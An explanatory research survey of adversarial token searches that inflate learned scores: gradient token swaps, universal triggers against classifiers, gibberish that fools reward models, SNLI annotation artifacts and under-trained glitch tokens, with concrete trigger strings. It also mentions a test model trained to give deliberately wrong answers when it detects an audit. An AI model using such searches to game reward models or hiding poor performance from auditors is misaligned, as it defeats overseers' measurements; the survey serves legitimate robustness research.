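# Token artifacts and spurious triggers in adversarially optimised prompts

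## How a search over tokens maximises a learned score

Adversarially optimised prompts are strings that a search procedure assembles, piece by piece, to raise a learned score, which is a number that a trained model computes from text. The score may be a classifier's probability, the output of a small detector attached to a language model, or the reward that a model of human preferences gives to an answer. Many of the strings are unreadable. In an early example, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for three words that would make a sentiment classifier mistake praise for criticism. They barred words that express sentiment, and the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those words to the start of each positive film review reduced the share that the classifier recognised as positive from 86.2% to 29.1%.

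The string expresses no opinion of any film. A token artifact is a high score like this, which the tokens produce even though the text lacks the property the score is supposed to measure. Artifacts matter because researchers treat learned scores as measurements, and developers train language models to raise those scores.

### From text to a number

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) worked with two vocabularies, one of about 128,000 tokens and one of about 256,000. The larger vocabulary has at least five entries for the word "love", which differ in capitalisation or in a leading space.

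The model stores a vector E_v, called an embedding, for each token v. The model's layers transform the embeddings step by step, and the values they compute are called activations. The vector h contains the activations at a chosen layer.

A linear probe turns h into a score by a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts that have a property and texts that lack it, records the activation vector h for each, and fits the weights w and the constant b so that texts with the property score higher. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

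A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each of its units is called an SAE feature. In the usual design, a feature's activation is again a weighted sum of the entries of h, with negative values set to zero. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *ContextBench* that SAEs are used because a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so individual neurons do not correspond to single features, whereas an SAE feature should ideally correspond to one concept.

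A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the model so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ is the function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of +17 is meaningful only relative to the rewards the same model gives other answers.

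All these scores are differentiable functions of the input embeddings, so one can calculate how a small change to the embedding at any position would affect the score. The search depends on this calculation.

### The token swap

Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change a text in tiny steps the way it can change the colour of an image. To get around this, *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats the replacement of one symbol by another as a movement in the input space and uses the gradient to predict its effect. Most later searches build on this method. The paper's main experiments changed single characters. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. Wallace and colleagues applied the same idea to token embeddings, and in that form the search for a high score f runs as follows.

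1. Start from any string of the chosen length, for instance the word "the" several times over.
2. Run the model forward to get f, then backward to get ∇f at each position. The gradient ∇f is a vector of the same size as an embedding, and it points in the direction in which a small movement would raise f fastest.
3. For each position and each token v in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from putting v there: (E_v − E_current)·∇f.
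4. Put the candidates with the highest estimates into the string, one at a time, and run the model on each to get its true score.
5. Keep the winner and return to step 2. Stop when no swap helps.

For example, if embeddings have two dimensions, with E_current = (0.2, 0.1) and ∇f = (1, −2), a candidate at (0.9, 0.0) has an estimated gain of 0.7 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.9. A candidate at (0.1, 0.5) ranks lower, with an estimated gain of −0.9, and the search drops it without running the model on it.

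A string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 250,000 possible single-token swaps, and comparing them exactly would take a forward pass for each. With the gradient, one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate how every swap would change the score. Wallace and colleagues found that the remaining multiplications took less computation than a single run of any model they studied. To find a trigger, a sequence that moves the score whatever text it accompanies, they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts before ranking the swaps.

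The estimate is first-order, so it is accurate only for tiny movements. Changing a token is a jump, which is why step 4 checks the candidates. The search can also stop too early. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) ran it sixty times on one neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 between runs. A single run therefore gives a lower bound on what the score can reach. Their version, which adds a penalty for text that is not fluent, kept eight strings and tried 32 variants of each in each of 300 rounds. Testing these 76,800 candidates took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

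A search can also work without gradients. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) had access only to the rewards. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses, then turned its tokens into gibberish with a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary. A reward model scored the gibberish, and that score served as the training signal. Searches with and without gradients have also been used to get past safety training.

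### More strings than any training set covers

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-token strings. Scoring them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years. Exhaustive search is feasible for single tokens, and Christian and colleagues used it to score every token in the vocabulary with each of ten reward models, as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. For longer answers they had to use token swaps instead.

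Training sets are tiny by comparison. The news classifier in the HotFlip experiments was trained on 120,000 texts, all of them journalism. Such data constrain the score on journalism but not on other kinds of strings. Readable text is a very small part of the space of strings, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and nothing in the objective keeps a search that maximises only the score within that part.

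A reward model can score most nonsense low and still give very high scores to the nonsense a search finds. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Sequences of random tokens got an average reward of −3.42, far below the +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. The gibberish from their search averaged +33.64 with one scrambling of the vocabulary and +43.78 with another. High-scoring nonsense is rare, but the space of token sequences is so large that it still contains many such strings, which the search can find.

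An early experiment suggests that a search is much less effective when it has to stay close to ordinary language. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried a word-level search on film reviews in which each new word had to be close in meaning to the old one and of the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they could change the classifier's verdict on only 41 reviews, about 2% of those it had classified correctly. Wallace's three added words, which had no such restrictions, did far more damage on the same collection of reviews. The comparison is loose, since the classifiers differed and adding three words is a bigger change than swapping two, but the gap is wide.

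A search does not always raise a learned score by much. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, using a gradient search for 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, at 50 tokens. The third model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the search failed on the third model because they computed its score as the minimum over all steps, so raising one step's score does not help if another's falls. That seems plausible, but the failure shows only that this optimiser, with these settings, did not find tokens that raised the score.

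### A toy example

Three dimensions are enough to show how an artifact arises. Suppose a probe is meant to detect medical advice from a three-dimensional activation vector. Axis 1 represents medical advice, axis 2 represents the use of bullet points, and axis 3 represents everything else in the text, such as its grammar and tone. In the training data, every text with medical advice has bullet points, and no other text does.

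Concept and cue then always have the same value, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. The weights (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) give identical scores on every training text. Standard fitting methods favour weights with a small sum of squares. That sum is 4 for the first two and 2 for the last, so the probe learns w = (1, 1, 0). We set b to zero and scale each h to length 1 before scoring it, roughly as a language model's normalisation layers do.

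| Text | h before scaling | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, advice with bullets | (1, 1, 3) | 2/√11 ≈ 0.60 |
| Ordinary text, advice without bullets | (1, 0, 3) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 |
| Ordinary text, bullets without advice | (0, 1, 3) | 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 |
| Ordinary text, neither | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |
| Bullets and nothing else | (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Advice and bullets, nothing else | (1, 1, 0) | 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 |

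On data like its training data, the probe separates the two classes perfectly, scoring one at 0.60 and the other at 0, so a held-out test set from the same source would not reveal a problem. Yet a row of empty bullets scores 1.0, well above any real medical advice.

Two things produce this result, and only one of them is the shared weight. The other is the scaling. Without it, the real advice would score 2 and the empty bullets 1. Scaling gives every vector the same total length, so whatever a sentence spends on grammar and tone counts against it. The gradient of the scaled score at (1, 1, 3) is about (0.25, 0.25, −0.16), which means that the search gains by adding concept, by adding cue, and also by removing everything else. A string that lacks grammar and subject matter is then a natural place for it to end up. (Without scaling the search would have another route, since a string with three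 times as much of the cue would score 3.)

The highest score in the table, 1.41, belongs to a vector with concept and cue in equal measure, and the gradient treats the two alike, so neither explains why a search would settle for the cue. The most likely reason is that a cue takes fewer tokens. One swap can insert a bullet, while a piece of medical advice needs several tokens that fit together and may add nothing to the score until the last is in place. Graham and colleagues observed this difficulty when they trained models to change their behaviour on a hidden password and then searched for it. Their method, the fluency-penalised search, recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never recovered one of two or three tokens.

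A search against a probe can still find meaningful content. One of the models in *ContextBench* gave deliberately wrong answers whenever the prompt contained signs of an audit. A search that aimed directly for wrong answers failed to find such prompts. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on examples of the audit prompts and searched along its direction. The resulting strings were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers nearly every time. In terms of the toy example, the probe must have put most of its weight on features that the model itself responds to.

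### Four sources of artifacts

A learned score can track something other than its intended property, such as bullet points. Most known cases come from tokenisation, formatting, memorised associations and regularities in the training data.

Tokenisation affects which triggers the search finds, because the search chooses from vocabulary entries that include fragments no writer would use alone. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service. Their search returned "##purchased another opponent shall testify unless actuarial opponent", where the two hash signs mark a piece that normally continues a word. Inserting this trigger in the middle of unfair clauses cut the detector's accuracy from 80.1% to 16.9%. Triggers became slightly weaker when Xu and colleagues excluded fragments, so the fragments contributed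 to the effect but were not its main cause. Entries that rarely appeared in the model's training data are a more extreme example of artifacts that come from the vocabulary.

Formatting, which covers punctuation, markup and layout, can raise a score without adding content. One of the reward models that Christian and colleagues examined gave "LOVE" a score of 4.562 as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest of any single token. A token-swap search on the same model and question found "** LOVE **", which scored 9.047. The asterisks, which usually mark bold type in plain text, nearly doubled the score.

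A memorised association is a link between words that the model learned from language in general. In one task from Graham and colleagues, a story ends with economists judging a politician's healthcare plan. The search had to rewrite one sentence so that the model would call the plan "rash" rather than "sound". It produced a sentence containing "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which raised the score through the medical sense of "rash", a symptom of shingles, instead of the intended sense.

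Regularities in the training data may not hold in other data. A cue is spurious if it correlates with a label in the training data but isn't the property that the label names. Xu and colleagues showed that such cues can be exploited without a search. They used word counts to find the eight words most strongly associated with the label "fair" in the training data, then inserted them into unfair clauses. Accuracy fell from 80% to around 60%. The optimised triggers reduced accuracy more.

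The sources overlap. For example, the bullets in the toy example are formatting, but they get their weight from a regularity in the data. Some shortcuts are also useful to a researcher. Graham and colleagues note that an SAE feature's strong response to a word pattern is a fact about the feature, and they sorted informative shortcuts from uninformative artifacts by hand.

### When a high score is without meaning

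Sorting by hand depends on who does it, and "gibberish" describes a reader's reaction, so a definition that two people can apply with the same result has to refer to the score. Tiwari and colleagues describe how a sound reward model should behave using ΔR, the reward after an edit minus the reward before it. ΔR should be close to zero for edits that keep the meaning, such as rephrasing, and strongly negative for edits that damage it, such as attaching the solution to a different question. A high score does not reflect the text's meaning when this pattern is reversed, so that the score survives edits that destroy the meaning and falls after edits that preserve it.

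Both halves are necessary, because a score can fail one and pass the other. Rephrasing changed the scores of two process reward models in that work by less than 0.1 for the great majority of solutions. When the solution was to a different question, one model's score typically dropped by about 0.8, as it should, and the other's hardly changed. The second model's score barely depends on the question, which is a serious fault but a different one from dependence on surface features. The character changes of Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate the reverse failure. Human readers classified the altered news stories almost as well as the originals (a median accuracy of 85.71% against 87.49%), so the meaning had survived, but the classifier misclassified every one of those stories.

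The second half of the definition is easy to apply to "** LOVE **", because removing the asterisks halves the score without changing the answer's meaning. It is harder to apply to "zoning tapping fiennes", which has no evident meaning to preserve. One can still change the review that follows the trigger. If the classifier's verdict stays negative whatever the review expresses, the score has persisted despite the loss of the original meaning.

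The definition deliberately leaves out readability. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) compared triggers for GPT-2 with ordinary sentences by averaging the model's final-layer vectors for each. The trigger "Historical theories earth sphericalitionally", which another team had optimised to produce flat-Earth text, lay closer to sentences about the flat Earth than to sentences on other subjects. It also lay close to sentences that reject the theory. Much of this closeness may come from the word "earth" and from "spherical" at the start of the last word, and an average of vectors is coarse evidence. Still, the model seems to represent the string's topic, if not its stance.

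## Trigger words that exploit regularities in the training data

Regularities in the training data are the easiest source of artifacts to verify, because anyone with the data can count them. The clearest case is a set of one-word triggers that Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 for classifiers trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each SNLI example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Another team had catalogued the corpus's regularities a year earlier, so Wallace and colleagues could compare their triggers with known flaws in the data.

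### One word in front of the hypothesis

A trigger has to work on any text, so the search minimises an average over a dataset D:

minimise over t: the average, over all x in D, of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here t is the trigger, x is a text, and "t; x" is the two joined together. ỹ is the wrong label the search targets, and the loss L is low when the classifier f gives ỹ a high probability. A word that fools the classifier on only one example has a high average loss, so the search favours patterns that the classifier applies across many examples.

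For triggers of several words, Wallace and colleagues combined the token swap with a beam search. The search goes through the trigger from left to right and keeps the few strings with the lowest loss, so an early choice can still be dropped later. For classifiers, beam search made little or no difference. For SNLI, they needed only one word and tried 40 candidates at each step. They averaged the gradients of two classifiers, ESIM and DA, and left a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search to test whether the triggers transfer to it.

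The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on examples whose correct label is entailment. The last column shows where DA's verdicts went.

| Word added | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo | DA's usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 | entailment (89.46%) |
| nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 | contradiction (99.43%) |
| never | 0.50 | 1.07 | 0.15 | contradiction (95.90%) |
| sad | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 | neutral (94.19%) |
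| scared | 1.13 | 0.74 | 1.01 | neutral (94.30%) |
| championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 | neutral (98.40%) |

In their abstract, Wallace and colleagues report a fall from 89.94% to 0.55%. These figures match the three models' average before the attack and their average with "championship" added. With "nobody" instead, the average is 0.23%.

The triggers transferred almost completely to DA-ELMo, whose accuracy fell by an average of 90 percentage points over the five words, slightly more than that of either model used to guide the search. Accuracy on neutral examples also fell sharply, by an average of 64 to 81 points. On contradictions, even the most effective words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points.

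### How crowd workers gave the labels away

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI. They saw a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources, it reached about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

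The clues came from shortcuts the workers took to write quickly. To produce a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To contradict a caption, they negated it or described an incompatible activity, such as "sleeping", which rules out nearly anything else a person might be doing in a photo. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

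Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts. They are a flaw in the distribution of the data and don't make any individual example wrong. They also inflated the scores of full classifiers. ESIM got 92.6% of examples right when the label could be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and 71.3% of the rest. For DA, the figures were 92.4% and 69.4%. Part of the gap may exist because the remaining examples are inherently harder. Accuracy of about 70% is still about twice the baseline, so the models had also learned something about inference.

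Other inference datasets share this problem with SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models beat the baseline on six of ten inference datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only accuracy is also high when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models write in similar ways.

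### Counting the association between a word and a label

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues ranked every word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would if they were independent, then takes the logarithm. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and "nobody" occurs in 40 of them, 36 of which are contradictions. Then p(word, label) is 36/3,000 = 0.012, while independence would give 40/3,000 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0044. The ratio is 2.7, so the PMI is ln 2.7 ≈ 0.99. A word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0, and with three equally common labels the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

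Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts to keep words with few occurrences from topping the list. If "nobody" occurs 40 times, 36 under one label and twice under each of the other two, its counts become 136, 102 and 102, and its PMI drops to 0.18. In a corpus a hundred times larger with the same proportions, its PMI after the same correction would be 0.95.

Wallace and colleagues ranked their triggers in the same way. Of all the words in SNLI, "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction, and the other nine triggers they list for that label were above the 97th percentile. They then took words directly from the ranking instead of searching for them. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut DA's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77% respectively. This is the strongest evidence that the triggers exploit the regularity, because counting words in the training data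 was enough to find them.

The triggers' failures are also consistent with this explanation. Triggers could rarely change a prediction to entailment, and several of the words the search found for that purpose had a low PMI, such as "conspicuous" at the 22nd percentile. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers recognise entailment mainly by the words the two sentences share. Gururangan and colleagues had found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger can't exploit this cue because it would have to match every premise.

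A recent rerun by Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, confirms that trigger words can exploit regularities in the training data. The hand-picked trigger "because" raised accuracy on neutral examples from 88.1% to 95.7%. The word is typical of neutral hypotheses, so it pushed the classifier towards the correct label.

One objection is that adding a word like "nobody" may change the hypothesis's meaning and make the new verdict right. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes this problem in a search for triggers against a fact-checking classifier, where the most potent triggers were often negations, such as "not" and "nowhere", that made the target label correct. The objection is somewhat plausible for "nobody" and "never" but weak for "championship" and "tv", which worked about as well without negating anything.

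### The explanation from geometry

Subhash and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023. They suggest that a trigger behaves like a vector in the region of embedding space that contains texts of the target kind, so the model responds to the trigger as if it were such a text. They also repeated the sentiment attack on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with a five-token trigger and to 0.4% with a ten-token trigger. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and to 1.6% with ten.

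On the geometric account, longer triggers are stronger because more tokens can capture more of the target texts' meaning. But annotation artifacts would produce the same trend, since each additional cue word would shift the prediction further, so the DistilBERT figures don't show which explanation is right. Subhash and colleagues tested the geometric account only on triggers for text generation and left sentiment analysis to future work.

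The two accounts differ in their other predictions. If triggers exploit artifacts, word counts should predict which words work, and every model trained on the same data should be vulnerable, however it represents words. If triggers work by their position in embedding space, a word that is rare in the training data should still work when its meaning is close to that of a strong cue, and transfer should depend on how similar the models' embeddings are. Subhash and colleagues observed transfer among models with the same tokenisation algorithm. On SNLI, though, triggers found using models that look up a fixed vector for each word transferred to DA-ELMo, which builds its word vectors from characters. This favours the artifact account. Neither team reports trying rare words with the right meaning on a classifier, which would be a more direct test.

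Word counts do not explain every trigger, however. When Xu and colleagues inserted the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" into unfair contract clauses, accuracy fell only from about 80% to 76%. This is partly because their data had nine fair clauses for every unfair one, so a word that occurs only in fair clauses has a PMI of just ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which almost any rare word can reach. A list chosen with a variant of PMI that gives more weight to frequent words reduced accuracy further, but still much less than the trigger they found by search. Wallace and colleagues also attacked a character-level sentiment classifier, and the string "u^{b" cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, an effect that is hard to attribute to word counts in film reviews.

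The two accounts are also compatible, since training on skewed data could cause the model to place "nobody" close to contradictions in its internal space. *MINIMAL* (2021) fits this reading. Its method uses no data, yet it recovers typical words for each class from a trained sentiment model, and these words match the sentiment of their class. Triggers built from them reduced accuracy about as much as triggers that Wallace's method found with data. The model's weights therefore hold enough of the regularity that an attacker does not need the dataset.

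### Replications and newer models

A student project by Arockiaraj and colleagues reran the 2019 experiments on the original datasets, so it tests the 2019 findings rather than newer models. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging worked nearly as well as following the gradient. On SNLI, random sampling found "sisters", which reduced accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the gradient search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.1%. Many words must work as triggers for this task, as one would expect if many words carry information about the label.

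Their sentiment results are less informative because they did not bar words that express sentiment, and the search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless". Adding those words to the start of a positive review makes it partly negative, so a classifier that changes its prediction is not clearly wrong.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to repair a sentiment classifier by repeatedly searching for triggers and retraining it on reviews that contained them. After a hundred rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss on ordinary reviews. They take this as a sign that the weakness came from the dataset. The gain supports this interpretation, but the classifier still misclassified about half of the attacked negative reviews.

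The best evidence for a current system comes from *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026). It studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question set by the developer, and generates no text. The questions were mostly about topic, such as whether a news item is about sports. Liu and colleagues barred words that name the topic, so that the trigger could not change the correct answer, and they left film reviews out of their totals because added words can change a review's sentiment. One trigger per dataset, found on ten documents, turned a correct and confident "yes" into "no" for 114 of 264 unseen documents (43%). Adding a neutral note instead changed none of the answers.

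These triggers don't seem to exploit a link between topic words and labels. Eight of the nine contained "no" or "false", the names of the negative answer, but none contained an instruction about what to answer. They also depended on exact wording and order. When Liu and colleagues altered them, no variant changed more than 4% of the verdicts. By contrast, "nobody" had worked on its own. Jev may have learned a general regularity about texts that discuss an answer, but nobody outside the company can check this by counting, because Jev's weights and training data are not public.

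Transfer on the newer models is uneven. When Liu and colleagues tested each trigger on the other eight datasets, each with its own question, it changed 18% of verdicts on average. One trigger, found on full-length scientific papers with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of verdicts on five other datasets. These results all concern transfer between tasks within a single model. For transfer between models, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Meade, Patel and Reddy, who found it poor and inconsistent among 13 open language models. Those triggers were meant to steer generated text rather than a classifier's verdict, so the comparison with the 2019 results is indirect. Still, the three SNLI classifiers were all trained on the same set of about half a million crowd-written sentences, while separately developed language models have no such common source of labels.

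## Vocabulary entries the model barely saw in training

Separately developed models can share a vocabulary because developers often reuse an existing tokeniser. A tokeniser gets its vocabulary from its own text collection, which is usually smaller than the model's training data and sometimes quite different. Some entries therefore hardly ever occur in the training data. The model has an embedding for each of these under-trained tokens but has learned almost nothing about them. Many authors call them glitch tokens because they can cause odd output.

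### How a rare string becomes a token

Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm splits a text collection into bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order.

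Suppose the text used to build a tokeniser contains the word "cab" five times and "ab" once. The pair a–b occurs six times and c–a five times, so the first merge creates "ab" and the second joins "c" and "ab" into "cab". Both entries stay in the vocabulary. If the model's training data contain "cab" a thousand times and "ab" nowhere else, the tokeniser turns every "cab" into a single token, and the token "ab" never appears in training.

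In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) examined 24 open models and found leftover fragments like this in many of them. Another common cause of rarely seen entries is a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for code, published their tokeniser's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd entries to a single document each. One document repeated a long run of Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

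A mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's can greatly increase the number of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same collection as its tokeniser. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7 7B, which uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different data.

What happens to the embedding of an absent token depends on the model's design. In most models the input and output embeddings are separate, and an input embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the text. In all other training steps only weight decay affects it, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step:

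E_v ← (1 − ηλ) · E_v

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, an embedding whose token is absent for 100,000 steps shrinks to about 5% of its initial length. Without weight decay, the embedding stays at its random starting value.

A token's output embedding changes during training even when the token is absent from the training text. The model assigns a probability to every vocabulary entry at every step, and training lowers the probability of all entries except the correct one. Entries that are never correct receive similar updates, so their output embeddings drift in a common direction.

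### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens while developing a search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen completion. The search ran through the continuous embedding space, which works only if tokens with related meanings lie close together. To check this, they clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre. The same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens), kept appearing where they had expected typical members of each cluster. Many of these tokens were among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

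When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions responded to similar requests by claiming not to have heard, spelling out unrelated words or insulting the user. For some tokens, its answer varied between runs, even at a setting that should always give the same output.

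Rumbelow and Watkins then tested the whole vocabulary on the GPT-3 model. A few thousand tokens failed, and they retested these on ChatGPT. That left 374 tokens, which they divided into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 "merely confused" ones. The second group contained many word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". A model that completes the word has learned something about the fragment, so a failed repetition does not prove that a token is under-trained.

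They suggested, as a possible and partial explanation, that the tokeniser's data included text from online shops, Reddit threads and game logs that the developers had left out of the model's training data. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

### Detecting under-trained tokens from their embeddings

Land and Bartolo could check the explanation on OLMo because its developers provided counts of how often each token occurred in training. Their detection method has three steps.

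1. Decode each vocabulary entry to text and encode it again. Set aside entries that do not come back as themselves, and those that are only part of a character.
2. Rank the remaining entries by an indicator computed from the embeddings. For models with separate input and output embeddings, the indicator is the length of the input embedding, and short ones are suspect. For models that use one matrix for both, it is 1 − cos(E_v, u), where u is the average embedding of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders. Small values are suspect.
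3. Take the most suspect 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one. Confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt.

On OLMo, the indicators correlated strongly with the training counts across the whole range from absent tokens to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible tokens. It confirmed 191, about nine tenths of them in the top 2% of the ranking.

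| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

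Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The figure for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, since 83% of its candidates were confirmed and more would likely have been found below the 2% cut-off. GPT-J has about three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, although the two models use essentially the same tokeniser. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed for GPT-J but not for GPT-2.

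The tokeniser and the data do not fully determine which tokens fail. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many tokens confirmed to fail. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Llama 2 models of different sizes had only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third. An artifact that depends on one of these tokens may therefore disappear in a larger model of the same family.

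### Abnormal activations and a search for uncertainty

Under-trained tokens also disturb the model's internal computation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and recorded the attention weights and the activations of the feed-forward layers. The feed-forward activations for normal tokens formed a dense cluster, while those for glitch tokens were widely scattered. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the attention weights for normal tokens were mostly between 0 and 0.2, while those for glitch tokens were concentrated between 0.8 and 1.

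GlitchProber detects glitch tokens with a probe trained on these differences. It tests whether the model can repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary, compresses the recorded activations to 75 dimensions and trains a classifier to separate the tokens the model failed to repeat from the rest. The classifier then screens the remaining tokens, and a repetition test checks each one it flags. Over five models this took 89 minutes on average, compared with about 27 hours for testing every token on three tasks. GlitchProber found 64.47% of the glitch tokens. Its precision was 100%, but the final repetition test guarantees this because the study defines a glitch token as one the model fails to repeat.

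That definition is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. It gives 6,425 glitch tokens for Llama 2 7B Chat, about a fifth of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base model, Llama 2 7B. The models differ, but the definitions probably account for most of the gap. The broader one counts a token after a single inexact repetition, so it must include many tokens of the "merely confused" kind. The abnormal activations are therefore averages over a mixed group, in which severely under-trained tokens may be a small minority.

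Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, a study that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, used the token swap to look for glitch tokens. The score they maximised is the entropy of the model's next-token prediction at the point where it should repeat the token t:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over all vocabulary entries v

Entropy is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The search starts from one token and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. It computes the true entropy of the eight with the highest estimates, checks whether the model can repeat them, and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. Larger neighbourhoods generally made the results worse, as expected, since the estimate is accurate only for small movements.

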